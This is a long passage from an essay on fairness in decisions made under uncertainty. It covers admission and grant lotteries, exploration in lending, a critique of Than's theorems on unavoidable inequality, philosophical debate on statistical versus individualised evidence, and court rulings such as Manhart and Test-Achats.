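| Expected utility per applicant, noisy grades | 0.010 | −0.078 |

The lottery admits the right number of people from each group, because the average probability that an applicant is able equals the true share of able applicants, 15.9 percent. It also gives able applicants better chances, especially those with noisy grades. But of the applicants it admits, 61 percent of those with accurate grades and 70 percent of those with noisy grades are not worth admitting, so by the university's own standard it would be better to admit nobody.

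Singh and colleagues themselves give an even more extreme example. A job portal has one majority candidate, who is worth 1, and $n$ minority candidates. One of the minority candidates is worth slightly more than 1 and the others are worth nothing, but the portal has no information about which one is best. Because the majority candidate is certainly not the best, the portal cannot recommend that person under the axiom and has to pick a minority candidate at random. If $n$ is 100 and the best candidate is worth 1.1, expected utility falls from 1 to 0.011.

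Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives the constrained portal far more reason to collect information about the minority. It would gain 1.089 from finding the hidden candidate, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary portal. Equalized odds gave the noisy-grade university a similar incentive. Singh and colleagues leave open whether their axiom always has this effect.

### Equal shares of the qualified

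Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, apply fairness to groups instead of individuals. They consider a program that decides the order in which admissions staff read applications, and staff who recognise qualified applicants without error. They want the ranking to reach the same share of qualified people in each group, as a lottery among all qualified people would on average.

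In their example, 12,000 people apply for 500 places. The program estimates that 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants each have a 90 percent chance of being qualified, and that the other 9,000 each have a 1 percent chance. It has so little information about the 2,000 minority applicants that it assigns each of them a 10 percent chance. These probabilities are correct on average, so about 990 majority and 200 minority applicants are qualified. The table is calculated from these numbers.

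| Order of reading | Files read to fill 500 places | Qualified majority applicants admitted | Qualified minority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 556 | 500 (51%) | 0 (0%) |
| Lottery matching each person's probability | 716 | 488 (49%) | 12 (6%) |
| Equal shares of the qualified | 1,302 | 416 (42%) | 84 (42%) |
| Random order | 5,042 | 416 (42%) | 84 (42%) |

The lottery in the second row follows Singh and colleagues' principle, and it hardly helps the minority. Only one in ten minority applicants is qualified, and the program can't tell which, so each gets a 10 percent chance of being drawn. A qualified majority applicant usually has a 90 percent chance. Because the lottery matches chances to the evidence, qualified applicants are less likely to be drawn when the evidence about them is weak. Rastogi and Joachims report that this kind of lottery typically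 fails their criterion when the program is less certain about one group.

Equal shares remove this disadvantage but require more than twice as much reading. At an hour of staff time per file, that may be reasonable, since nobody unqualified gets a place. The criterion is harder to defend when nobody reads the files before admission. To give 84 qualified minority applicants a place, the university would then have to admit about 840 people, of whom 756 are unqualified. Even with readers, the program has no basis for choosing which 840 of the 2,000 identical-looking files to open, so a lottery within the group is still the natural way to choose.

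### Lotteries for research money

Several research funders now allocate some of their grants by lot. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which started using lotteries in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019, and other adopters include the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation. Supporters hope that lotteries will save reviewers from long arguments over near-ties, encourage risky proposals and reduce the effect of reviewers' bias.

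Most of these funders set a minimum standard and draw lots among all proposals that meet it. The Swiss foundation instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. If it has money for $k$ grants, it uses the estimate for the $k$-th best proposal as a provisional funding line. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

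Goldberg and colleagues object to the reasoning behind the Swiss method, in which the foundation derives its ranges from a full probability model of quality and review scores. They prove that with such a model, some non-random selection always maximises expected utility, whatever the utility function. The same argument rules out coin tosses for the factory, except in a tie. A funder that trusts its probabilities and cares only about expected results therefore doesn't need a lottery.

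Their own method, MERIT, is for funders who don't trust their probabilities. It assumes that the funder knows only the ranges. If one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, the first is better, and if the ranges overlap, either might be better. MERIT then chooses the lottery that selects as many of the truly best $k$ proposals as possible, on average over the draws, under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow.

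With one grant and two overlapping proposals, the calculation is short. If the funder picks the first with probability $p$, it expects to select the better proposal with probability $p$ in one possible world and $1-p$ in the other. The worse of these is

$$\min(p,\,1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. A fixed choice guarantees nothing, while a coin toss guarantees a half. The applicants with averages of 3.9 and 3.8 would also get equal chances if their ranges overlapped, compared with 64 and 36 percent under Singh and colleagues' axiom, because MERIT ignores how much the ranges overlap.

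MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. In a simple draw among proposals above a minimum standard of 5, one rated between 5 and 6 might win over one rated between 8 and 9. In simulations based on Swiss grant reviews and two machine-learning conferences, MERIT did about as well as existing methods in expected utility and, as expected of a method that optimises for the worst case, better in the worst case. The choice therefore depends on whether a funder should plan for the least favourable ranking. Planning for the worst case makes sense if the funder has no idea how review scores relate to scientific success, but it discards information if the funder has good records of past grants.

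### Broome's argument and the better-supported candidate

None of this explains why a lottery would be fair to the applicants. The philosopher John Broome gave an influential answer in his 1990 essay *Fairness*. He distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to the person who would receive a good, from other reasons for giving it to them, such as the benefit to third parties. He argues that fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength.

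When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, such as a kidney, it cannot be shared in proportion to their claims. Those who miss out get nothing, though their claims are as strong as the winner's. Broome argues that a lottery makes this less unfair, because an equal chance is a partial substitute for the good itself. A lottery can also reduce unfairness when claims are slightly unequal. Giving the kidney to the person with the strongest claim satisfies that claim in full and the next strongest not at all, which is far out of proportion to the small difference between them. Broome also accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so one should choose directly if a lottery would do much more harm.

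His argument fits the mismeasured group well if claims depend on the evidence, because the university then has equal reason to admit each member. It fits less well if claims depend on actual ability, because only half of the group then have a claim, but the lottery gives everyone in it a chance. A defender can reply that the university owes people a decision based on what it can find out, and that the most it can do is treat people with the same evidence the same way.

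The main objection to drawing lots is that it can ignore differences in the evidence. A lottery between the applicants with averages of 3.9 and 3.8 will sometimes reject the first, and the employer can give that person no reason except the draw. The applicant might fairly complain that the employer knowingly set aside evidence in their favour. Singh and colleagues answer that a strict ranking is often little better. Choosing an average of 3.91 over one of 3.90 is essentially a random tie-break, though it is easier to defend in public.

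The argument that small gaps between applicants are arbitrary supports a lottery when the gaps are tiny, and ignoring the evidence then also does little harm. The argument weakens as the evidence improves. If one applicant is 90 percent likely to be better than another, a lottery that rejects that person one time in ten needs a stronger reason.

The case for drawing lots is stronger when similar decisions are repeated. If ten employers all rank these two applicants by their averages, the second gets no offers. If each employer instead draws separately, with a 36 percent chance for the second applicant, that applicant gets at least one offer in about 99 percent of cases. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about online shops, where repeated draws even out the results and let outsiders check that the shop randomises. In a single high-stakes decision, chances are equal only before the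 draw, and nobody can verify afterwards that the draw was honest.

### What a cautious bank never learns

A lottery spreads the consequences of missing information across people, but it doesn't supply that information. Gathering more data can, though an institution's own decisions limit what it can observe. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers use the term *selective labels* for outcomes recorded only for people who received a favourable decision.

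Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, study what happens when a bank learns from records of this kind. The bank gains $1-c$ from a repaid loan, loses $c$ on a default, and gains 0 from a rejection, so it should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least $c$. They prove that if the bank's first rule rejects some people who are worth lending to, a new cut-off rule can fit the bank's records perfectly well and still be worse than the best rule.

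The records contain no loans to the rejected people, so a rule that continues to reject them fits the records as well as any other. If the bank uses such a rule, the next set of records will have the same gap. More years of data don't help, because they describe the same kinds of borrowers.

Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and the bank has never lent to people without a credit history. It thinks their repayment rate is equally likely to be 90 percent or 60 percent, so it expects 75 percent of them to repay. Each loan then has an expected value of −0.05, and the optimal policy for today's applicants from this group is to reject them all.

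If the bank nevertheless lends to 20 of them chosen at random, it expects to lose 1 in total. It could then continue lending if at least 16 repay and stop otherwise. This rule would reach the wrong conclusion only about 5 percent of the time, whichever rate is true. If another 1,000 such people apply, the expected gain from what the bank has learned is about 43. So the bank should make these 20 loans if it also counts future applicants, but not if it considers each applicant separately. The conflict is between a short-term goal and a longer-term one, and the best policy for the longer-term goal includes some randomness.

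Kilbertus and colleagues recommend policies that give people a chance of a favourable decision even when the current prediction is too low. The same reasoning applies to the mismeasured group. A university that takes low grades at face value rejects everyone in that group and never discovers that half of them are able. If it admits some of them by lot, it will soon notice that their grades are misleading.

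But trying people out can't make up for knowing too little about each person, because it only adds more cases. The university that admits by lot will learn that the grades it uses are misleading, but it will need a different exam to tell who is able.

### Simulations of trying people out

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, propose taking chances on the people about whom the bank is least certain. Let $\hat p$ be an applicant's estimated chance of repaying and $\Delta$ the margin of error. The bank considers approving the applicant if

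$$\hat p+\Delta>\text{cut-off}.$$

With a cut-off of 70 percent, an estimate of 65 percent with a margin of 10 points would qualify, but the same estimate with a margin of 3 points would not. Groups that banks have excluded in the past tend to have wider margins, which would count against their members under the ordinary rule. This rule gives them more chances instead, without looking at group membership.

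Lee and colleagues compared several strategies with an ordinary rule, using 20,000 simulated loan applicants who arrived in successive quarters and six kinds of bias in the data. A repaid loan earned 40 percent, and the bank set aside 2, 5 or 10 percent of each quarter to try out uncertain applicants. One strategy chose these applicants at random, another favoured those more likely to repay, and a third chose among those whose 95 percent margin of error included the cut-off.

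In the main comparison, the three exploring strategies performed much like the ordinary rule. Most of the improvement in fairness came from a fourth method, which trains the program on a different goal that includes an estimate of what rejected loans would have returned. This method involves no exploration.

According to the main text, this fourth method reduces profit little or not at all, but in the appendix, which covers more kinds of bias, it is the least profitable of the five. Favouring uncertain applicants who were more likely to repay earned the most there in nearly every condition. That strategy and the one based on margins of error tended to produce smaller gaps in approval rates than the ordinary rule. No method did best under every kind of bias, and one kind left large gaps whichever method the bank used.

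The simulated bank also began with a quarter in which it had the outcome for every applicant, including those it would have rejected. Real banks lack such records, and without them exploration might matter more. Lee and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations of a mechanism and do not show how large the benefit would be for an actual lender.

### Is inequality unavoidable when data are limited?

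Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, offers three theorems about unequal errors between groups, and concludes that better data and algorithms cannot eliminate them in general. The first theorem is sound and easy to prove. Let $a_b$ be a rule's average error for group $b$, which makes up a share $p_b$ of the population, and $a_{\bar b}$ its error for everyone else. The overall error is

$$a=p_b\,a_b+(1-p_b)\,a_{\bar b}.$$

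If no rule can reduce the error for group $b$ below some level $a_b^*$, then requiring equal errors across groups makes the overall error at least $a_b^*$. For example, suppose the best possible error is 20 percent for a tenth of the population and zero for everyone else. The overall error can be as low as 2 percent, but requiring equal errors raises it to 20 percent. This is levelling down, as when a university adds noise to accurate grades. The third theorem applies the same reasoning to errors caused by too limited a type of model.

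The second theorem makes a more surprising claim, that limited data lead to inequality even when a perfect rule exists. Than measures inequality by the ratio

$$\varepsilon=\frac{a_{\bar b}}{\max(a_b,\,c)},$$

where $c$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For any way of learning from a fixed number of cases, there is a population for which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Than concludes that no learning procedure can consistently avoid unequal performance.

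The conclusion does not follow, because a rule can meet the bound while treating both groups exactly alike. If both groups have the same error and it is at least $c$, the ratio is 1, which is greater than 1/4. For example, tossing a coin for every person is wrong half the time in both groups, whatever the population, so its ratio is always 1 as long as $c$ is at most 1/2. A theorem showing that inequality is unavoidable would have to bound the ratio away from 1.

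The bound limits accuracy for people outside group $b$, but not the difference between the two parts of the population. The proof divides the people outside group $b$ into at least twice as many types as there are cases, and a coin toss determines the correct answer for each type. The learner has seen at most half of the types and can only guess about the others, so its error outside group $b$ is at least 1/4 on average.

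Than's further claim, that strict fairness may require exponentially more data, has a similar weakness. The claim depends on how fast $c$ shrinks as the data grow, but $c$ only affects how one measures inequality and does not constrain the rule. In the proof's worst case, the overall error is at least $(1-p_b)/4$ for every choice of $c$.

Small samples often make rules less accurate for rare groups, as Chen and colleagues' variance term describes. A decision maker can reduce this error by collecting more cases, and the second theorem gives no reason to think the resulting gap between groups must remain.

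### The price of better data

Gathering data takes time. Lee and colleagues report that in one of Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, policies that made decisions partly by chance overtook the fixed rule only at the 50th step. An online lender might complete 50 rounds of decisions in a year, but a university that admits students once a year would need 50 years.

Better data are often more private. An employer who wants to measure people's strength has to examine their bodies, and a doctor who wants a complete family history has to ask about relatives who have not agreed to share their medical information. Even checking whether a rule is less accurate for a minority requires recording who belongs to that minority. People with the most reason to distrust an institution may be the least willing to provide such information, so their records may remain the poorest.

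Trying people out puts others besides the decision maker at risk. If only 60 percent of people without a credit history can repay, the bank's trial leaves about 8 of its 20 borrowers in default, with debts and a damaged credit record. The calculation that favoured the trial counted only the bank's profit. When a court releases defendants on bail to see what happens, the people at risk include their possible victims. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who give their consent, a borrower may never learn that the loan was an experiment.

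A random procedure may give different answers to two people with identical applications. Lee and colleagues warn that this could conflict with European non-discrimination law, though they say the question needs more legal analysis. They also cite research suggesting that people judge a random procedure partly by how familiar it is, so applicants may accept a public draw more readily than a hidden random step in a program.

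A decision maker will not always find better data worth buying. In the mismeasured group, a perfect test of ability would be worth 0.40 per applicant to the university, which could then admit exactly the able half. A university that considers only its own utility should therefore buy the test if it costs 0.1 but not if it costs 0.5, even though the able applicants might gladly pay the difference.

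Jørgensen and colleagues recommend collecting better data when no realisable policy seems fair, and they list how to choose those data as an open question. But the university still needs a policy for the people who have already applied, because postponing the decision has the same effect on them as rejection.

For the mismeasured group, drawing lots is a good interim policy. It does no worse than the alternatives, gives everyone the same chance and produces evidence about the grades. For the university with noisy grades, however, a lottery matched to the evidence would be worse than admitting nobody, so the university has better reason to keep its optimal policy while it improves the exam. Able applicants with noisy grades will continue to face the higher bar until the new exam is ready.

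## Does it wrong people to judge them by statistics about others?

An able applicant who faces the higher bar because her group's grades are noisy may say that the university judged her by her group. *Differences That Make a Difference* imagines the same protest from an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children, but whose prospective employer expects young women to do so. Both may accept that the statistics are correct. They object to the judgment anyway, and one can write out their objection as an argument:

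1. The decision rests on a generalisation about a group I belong to.
2. Such a generalisation is not evidence about me in particular.
3. I have a claim to a decision based on evidence about me in particular.
4. So the decision wrongs me, even if the generalisation is true.

### A verdict from attendance figures

In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer retells a good test case invented by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 spectators but only 499 tickets, so 501 people got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator, and the counts are their only evidence. In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not, and the chance that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1 percent.

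Cohen thought it would be profoundly unjust for the organisers to win. But a court that considers all wrong verdicts equally bad would rule against anyone whose probability of liability is above one half, and every spectator's is just above it. If the organisers sued all 1,000, the court's best policy would be to rule against everyone, because that would produce 499 wrong verdicts, while ruling against nobody would produce 501.

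Schauer thinks the puzzle comes largely from the law's all-or-nothing verdicts. If a ticket costs a dollar, a statistician could charge each spectator 50.1 cents, and the organisers would recover exactly the $501 they lost. The organisers would no longer be overpaid, but the 499 honest spectators could still complain, because they would pay about $250 between them for other people's fraud.

### What makes evidence individual

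Anyone who claims that attendance figures are not evidence about the spectator must say what would be. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson offers an account in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She imagines a cab that causes an accident at night. The injured driver could see that it was a cab but not its colour. Red Cab runs six out of ten cabs in town and Green Cab runs the rest, so the chance that a red cab was responsible is 60 percent. In another of her cases, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at the same man. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills him. The chance it came from Tice's gun is 95 percent, but Thomson expects people to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

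She suggests that Red Cab's share of the market lacks the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. Other evidence could have such a connection. If a witness thought the cab looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. And if a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks away soon afterwards, his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

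If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both this gap and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant. Thomson therefore counts these statistics as individualised evidence for that applicant's claim of discrimination.

Thomson accepts that individualised evidence need not make guilt more probable, so she has to explain its value another way. Suppose Alfred knows only that Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95 percent sure that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, and if Bert does lose, Alfred was lucky to be right. If he tells Bert "I know you will lose" and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert can complain whatever the result. A jury's verdict is a similar assurance, because others will rely on it to impose a penalty. Thomson has considerable sympathy for the view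 that a verdict is unjust if the jury can be right only by luck.

This account fits some decisions better than others. A factory can reject newcomers without asserting that any of them is weak, since it is only declining to take a risk. But a school grade is a statement about a student, and universities rely on it. That may be one reason England's calculated grades caused such anger in 2020.

The causal test also gives awkward results outside the courtroom. In the hair-length example, sex influences both hair and strength, much as drunkenness explained both crashes. Hair length would therefore seem to count as individualised evidence of strength. Thomson requires the connection to be "appropriate" and could say that this one isn't, but she would then need to explain what makes a connection appropriate.

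### Is all evidence about groups?

Schauer doubts that the distinction matters much. The case behind Thomson's example began in Massachusetts in 1941, when a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that route, but the courts refused to let a jury consider her claim, because a private or chartered bus might have been responsible.

Schauer asks what would have happened if Smith had claimed to have seen the company's name on the bus, on a foggy night, from at least 300 feet away and without her glasses. The same court would almost certainly have let the jury hear her testimony, even if it was less reliable than the inference from the licence.

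An eyewitness report can even be more likely wrong than right. In an example by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 percent of a town's cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that a blue cab caused an accident. In 100 cab accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green cabs for blue ones. The chance that the cab was green is therefore 59 percent.

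Schauer also argues that evidence that seems direct depends on generalisations. A blind passenger who testifies that a bus passed the car can recognise the sound only because similar sounds have usually come from buses, and Schauer thinks sight works in much the same way. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie". We infer that they are a couple because usually only couples talk like that.

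Thomson had anticipated this objection. She could accept that our confidence in every causal claim ultimately rests on statistics, because her distinction concerns what the evidence is causally connected to. Schauer's point about reliability is harder to answer. A court that prefers individualised evidence to more accurate statistics will make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes will harm innocent people. Anyone who insists on individualised evidence has to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to have it.

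### What it takes to treat someone as an individual

People who want to be judged on evidence about themselves often claim a right to be treated as an individual. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, distinguishes two meanings of this phrase. The first is deciding case by case, as the football manager Harry Redknapp did when he made exceptions to his players' training. This is often wise, but it can apply to dogs too, as when a town tests each dog for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. The second is a demand for respect that applies only to persons.

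The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson bases the demand to respect people as individuals on autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. In his view, this respect requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices people have made, if it is relevant and reasonably available, and leaving room for them to choose differently in future. A bar association that rejects a former convict despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation fails to respect that person as an individual.

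But respect never requires leaving out true and relevant facts, and Eidelson argues that it can require using race. If bias has distorted students' records, an evaluator who ignores race will misread what some of them have achieved. The university with biased grades is an example, since it can recognise its penalised applicants' ability only by taking their group into account.

In a 2011 article, *We Are All Different*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a simpler standard, that we treat people as individuals if we use all relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. His account differs from Eidelson's over facts that people did not choose. A life insurer that overlooks an applicant's healthy genes falls short of Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, but on Eidelson's account it is worse to overlook that the applicant gave up smoking.

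*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) gives an example against a general ban on judging people by their group. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store asks a stranger in uniform for help. She judges the stranger by apparent group membership and wrongs nobody. Beeghly thinks Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts avoid such absurd results, but she argues that neither fully explains when and why stereotyping is wrong.

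An accurate statistic does not always remove the complaint either. In 1965 a lunch counter in Philadelphia refused to serve anyone who looked gay, because its managers considered young gay customers troublemakers. Beeghly argues that the protesters' objection would have stood even if these customers had been rowdier on average. The staff could see how each customer behaved, so they did not need to guess.

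### What the gatecrasher can complain about

"You judged me by my group" can be read as an objection to any use of group membership. The spectator at the rodeo would then have a complaint, but so would the stranger in the grocery store. Almost any decision made without complete information would wrong someone, including one based on a degree or a doctor's knowledge of similar patients. It is hard to believe that people have a claim against all such decisions.

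Someone might also complain that the decision maker ignored available information. This complaint is clearly justified if the spectator kept a ticket stub and the court refuses to look at it, but not if there is no other evidence. An optimal policy avoids this objection because it uses every usable input that would improve the decision. Clara, the strong applicant with long hair, cannot say that the employer overlooked her strength, because the employer had no way to see it.

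Finally, the complaint can be that the decision maker should have looked for better information. The organisers ran the gate and could have stamped the hand of everyone who paid. Ruling against nobody would produce 501 wrong verdicts. Relying on the attendance count reduces that number by only two, while perfect evidence would have reduced it to zero. Relying on the count also means that buying a ticket doesn't protect people from being sued.

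Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, suggests that a general constraint on rational inquiry might explain why people trust statistical evidence less. On this account, the support we need before accepting a claim plausibly depends on what is at stake if we are wrong. A court should then demand more support before convicting someone than a shop does before recommending a book. The same reasoning supports Clara's complaint if her employer could easily have arranged a lifting test.

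Some unease would remain even if the organisers had stamped every hand and rain had washed off the ink. Thomson's point about luck may explain that unease, but her point applies mainly to decisions that pass judgment on someone, such as a guilty verdict. In hiring, lending and admissions, people have better grounds to complain about information the institution ignored or failed to seek than about its use of statistics as such.

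### Predictions about people with coins

Critics often support the complaint by showing that a program makes more mistakes about one group than another. ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that the same score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration. Computer scientists then proved that, in general, no prediction can meet both standards unless it is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the predicted outcome.

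In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most such criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reports this chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. No other method is expected to do as well, and the predictor does not use people's room assignments.

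In Room A, 12 people have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have a 0.125 chance. In Room B, 10 people have a 0.6 chance and 10 have a 0.4 chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, half the people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| People who get tails, wrongly predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
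| People who get heads, wrongly predicted tails | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

For each of these rows, a proposed criterion of fairness requires the values to be equal. The predictor violates all of these criteria, as well as two based on ratios of the figures. Hedden considers eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration. He concludes that unequal figures may be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves.

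Room B resembles the group with noisy grades, because the available information is less informative about its members. Jørgensen and colleagues consider the university's policy unfair, but Hedden finds nothing unfair about the coins. The cases may differ because nobody can learn more about a coin before it lands, while a better exam would reveal an ability that applicants already have. If so, the error rates matter in admissions because they point to information that the university could still obtain.

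*People Are Not Coins*, a published reply, makes a related distinction between kinds of prediction. A coin's label states a fact about that coin, whereas a lender's risk score is usually an estimate from what other borrowers did. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper's authors agree that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision, but say that Hedden's argument does not cover most systems in use today.

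Others doubt that even calibration is required. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't regard ordinary hiring as unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration, and he sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Calibration also doesn't ensure that a predictor uses the available evidence. A predictor that gave everyone in both rooms a score of 0.5 would be calibrated, since half the people in each room get heads, but it would ignore every label.

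Hedden acknowledges that his rooms, unlike race and sex, have no history of oppression and no influence on people's prospects. He also limits his claim to predictions. A fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision, and he suggests it may be better to change the decision, or the social conditions behind it, than to alter the prediction.

In a footnote, Hedden considers coins without labels. Everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30 percent chance, so a calibrated predictor has to judge people by their room alone. He allows that this may be a real dilemma, but if one requirement has to go, he would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

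### When courts reject true statistics

Courts have had to decide whether people can object to being judged by a generalisation that everyone accepts as true. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women equal monthly pensions, but it required female employees to contribute 14.84 percent more than men because women live longer on average. This reduced women's take-home pay. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this was illegal sex discrimination. It stressed that the employment statute protects individuals. Many women die earlier than the average man, and the Court concluded that a true generalisation about women did not justify charging them all more.

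This costs the other employees money. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pension pays 10,000 a year, and that men draw it for 15 years on average and women for 19. Leaving interest aside, a man's pension costs 150,000 on average and a woman's 190,000. If equal numbers of men and women contribute equally, each pays 170,000, and men on average pay 20,000 more than they get back. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, objected that the ruling favoured women at men's expense. The majority answered that all insurance involves such subsidies, since healthy people pay for the sick, and that only habit makes a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair.

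The Court also limited the effects of its decision. It refused to order refunds, partly because unexpected costs could endanger pension funds. It also left employers free to give retiring men and women equal sums to buy pensions on the open market, where insurers could still offer women less per month.

The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive banned insurers from setting premiums and benefits by sex but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It did so on the narrow ground that the directive assumed men and women were in comparable situations, so an exception without a time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

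Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had gone further, arguing that life expectancy depends on things like work, diet and smoking, and that insurers used sex as a substitute because it was easy to record.

Critics pointed out that equal prices would raise car insurance premiums for young women, who have fewer serious accidents than young men, and reduce the yearly income men could get from an annuity. Insurers could also replace sex with proxies. European Commission guidelines allowed them to keep charging more for powerful engines, even though men are more likely to drive cars with them.

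*Manhart* is hard to explain as a complaint about information the department ignored or failed to seek. The department could have asked about smoking, but no inquiry would have revealed when each worker would die. Aigner and Cain's defence of paying workers their expected productivity would, if anything, support the department, because the department charged each sex the expected cost of its pensions.

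Both rulings are easier to understand as bans on particular inferences than as applications of a general right against statistics. Insurers may still use age in many contracts. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*, describes the American rules similarly, as formal limits on the means of pursuing equality that do not make group membership irrelevant to every decision. A society may have good reasons for such limits if generalisations have harmed a group in the past. Eidelson adds that social conventions can make an otherwise harmless inference insulting. These reasons apply to sex and race but hardly to rodeo spectators.

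### Experiments on the intuition

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people respond to "forbidden base rates", true statistics that people consider it wrong to use. One task concerned home insurance for neighbourhoods with different risks. People committed to racial equality were the least willing to use statistics correlated with race, and the angriest at others who did. Those who had unknowingly used such statistics then tried to reaffirm that they were fair-minded.

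Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, looked at whether people follow the standard they apply to others. In one example, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and someone judges the man more likely to be a doctor. Bayes' rule for updating probabilities gives the odds as

$$\frac{P(\text{doctor}\mid\text{surgery})}{P(\text{not}\mid\text{surgery})}=\frac{P(\text{surgery}\mid\text{doctor})}{P(\text{surgery}\mid\text{not})}\times\frac{P(\text{doctor})}{P(\text{not})}.$$

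Suppose the odds of being a doctor are 3 to 1 for the man and 1 to 3 for the woman before we know that both performed surgery. If doctors are 20 times as likely as others to perform surgery, learning this raises the probability of being a doctor to 98 percent for him and 87 percent for her. The probabilities still differ because the starting odds were different.

Participants criticised the morality and intelligence of a person who rated two individuals unequally. They shared less money with this person and paid to punish them. But when participants made the judgment themselves, they also rated the two individuals unequally, in line with Bayes' rule.

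This inconsistency doesn't show whether people are wrong to condemn the inference or wrong to make it. They might also think it acceptable to hold such a belief privately but insulting to express it. The experiment also doesn't test whether the inference wrongs anyone, which is a moral question.

Another result counts more strongly against the general complaint that nobody should draw conclusions from group statistics. According to Medical Xpress (2019), participants did not criticise the statistical judgment when it concerned a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. If they held the general view, they should have objected in these cases too. They may be reacting to something narrower, such as the harm of doubting women's place in prestigious professions. The participants were online, though Cao and colleagues note that online samples tend to give results similar to laboratory ones.

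Tetlock and colleagues' findings also suggest that the intuition depends on people's values. People who care about racial equality may notice a wrong that others miss, so this dependence doesn't discredit the intuition. But anyone who uses it as evidence for or against a policy cannot assume that everybody shares it.

An earlier study, *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2017), gives a practical reason to distrust group-based judgments. Participants relied on group differences even when the facts about an individual had made them irrelevant. For example, if only doctors can perform surgery, a woman who has performed it is certainly a doctor, whatever the share of women among doctors. A norm against judging people by their group could therefore make human judgments more accurate, even though an ideal decision maker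 would not need it.

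## What reasoning can decide between the available policies?

The higher bar may be unfair to an able applicant with noisy grades even if the university has no fairer policy available. A critic who claims that a fairer policy exists has to name another realisable policy and compare the two. Jørgensen and colleagues call the university's two bars intuitively unfair but know of no clearly better rule. They write that when a university has to choose a policy, "it may be too late to satisfy demographic parity".

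Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) distinguish two kinds of theories of justice in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Some set a criterion, such as equality, that we can check by looking at a single outcome. Others aim to maximize something, so we can apply them only by comparing the feasible outcomes. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. Giving each person four units satisfies the criterion of equality, but everyone dies. A criterion can show that something is wrong with a policy, but we have to compare the feasible outcomes to choose a replacement.

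### The policy closest to the oracle

Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a decision maker with a fair goal should never knowingly choose a worse policy. Their argument has three premises.

1. If the goal is fair, the oracle policy gives people what they should get.
2. A policy's undesert measures how far it falls short of the oracle.
3. Of the realisable policies, the one that falls short least is the best choice.

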